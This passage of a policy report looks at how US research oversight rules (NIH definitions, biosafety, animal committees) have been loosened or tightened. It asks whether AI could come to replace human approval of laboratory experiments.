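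Governments can also tighten rules for political reasons, even when no accident has happened. *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest* (Seger, 2026) reports that NIH barred the use of its funds for research on fetal tissue from elective abortions in the same month that it narrowed its definition of a clinical trial. The 2026 biosafety proposals would also loosen some rules and tighten others. *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (Bhattacharya, 2025) announced less bureaucracy for some recombinant research and oversight of more kinds of risk. The draft that followed would apparently bring much exempt work back under review, but let a single committee member approve it.

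How long a requirement lasts depends partly on its legal form. NIH changed its definition of a clinical trial with about four months' notice, while revising the Common Rule took seven and a half years. Only Congress can abolish animal committees, because the Animal Welfare Act itself requires them. But an agency can reduce how much work reaches the committees without Congress, as NIH did in 2014 when it issued guidance that let veterinarians and staff handle many changes to animal protocols.

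### Can this record predict what happens with AI?

These five changes are a small sample, all from the United States and most made by NIH. In each one, regulators either moved a decision from one group of people to another or trusted a human investigator to work without approval. None let software give an approval that a person used to give. These changes can help predict which experiments would lose human review first, but not whether the public would accept a machine as the reviewer.

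Capable AI would probably increase the pressure. A seven-week wait for a committee matters more to a project that AI could finish in a month than to one that takes three years. The evidence of safety that regulators want would also accumulate faster. If a laboratory runs n similar experiments without an accident, it can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3/n. GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments for Ginkgo in six months. If that many similar experiments caused no accidents, the limit would be about 1 in 12,000. Biologists took years to gain comparable experience with K-12. But the calculation works only if the next experiment resembles the earlier ones, and researchers often use AI to find something new. It also assumes that laboratories notice and report their accidents, which many gene therapy researchers in the 1990s failed to do.

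An accident could reverse the trend quickly, particularly if the public blamed an AI system for it. FDA's response to the manufacturer in Michigan suggests that regulators may first respond to a failure by demanding a human reviewer. By contrast, the EU's draft Annex 22 would accept more testing of a model in place of some human checks.

First trials in volunteers are likely to keep human approval longest, because the possible harm is obvious and several bodies would have to give up their roles. A regulator could exempt low-risk experiments in cells and microbes if an approved program had screened them, much as NIH exempted work with E. coli K-12 in 1981. The law would then require no one to approve those experiments, and the regulator could make this change without giving software a seat on the committee.
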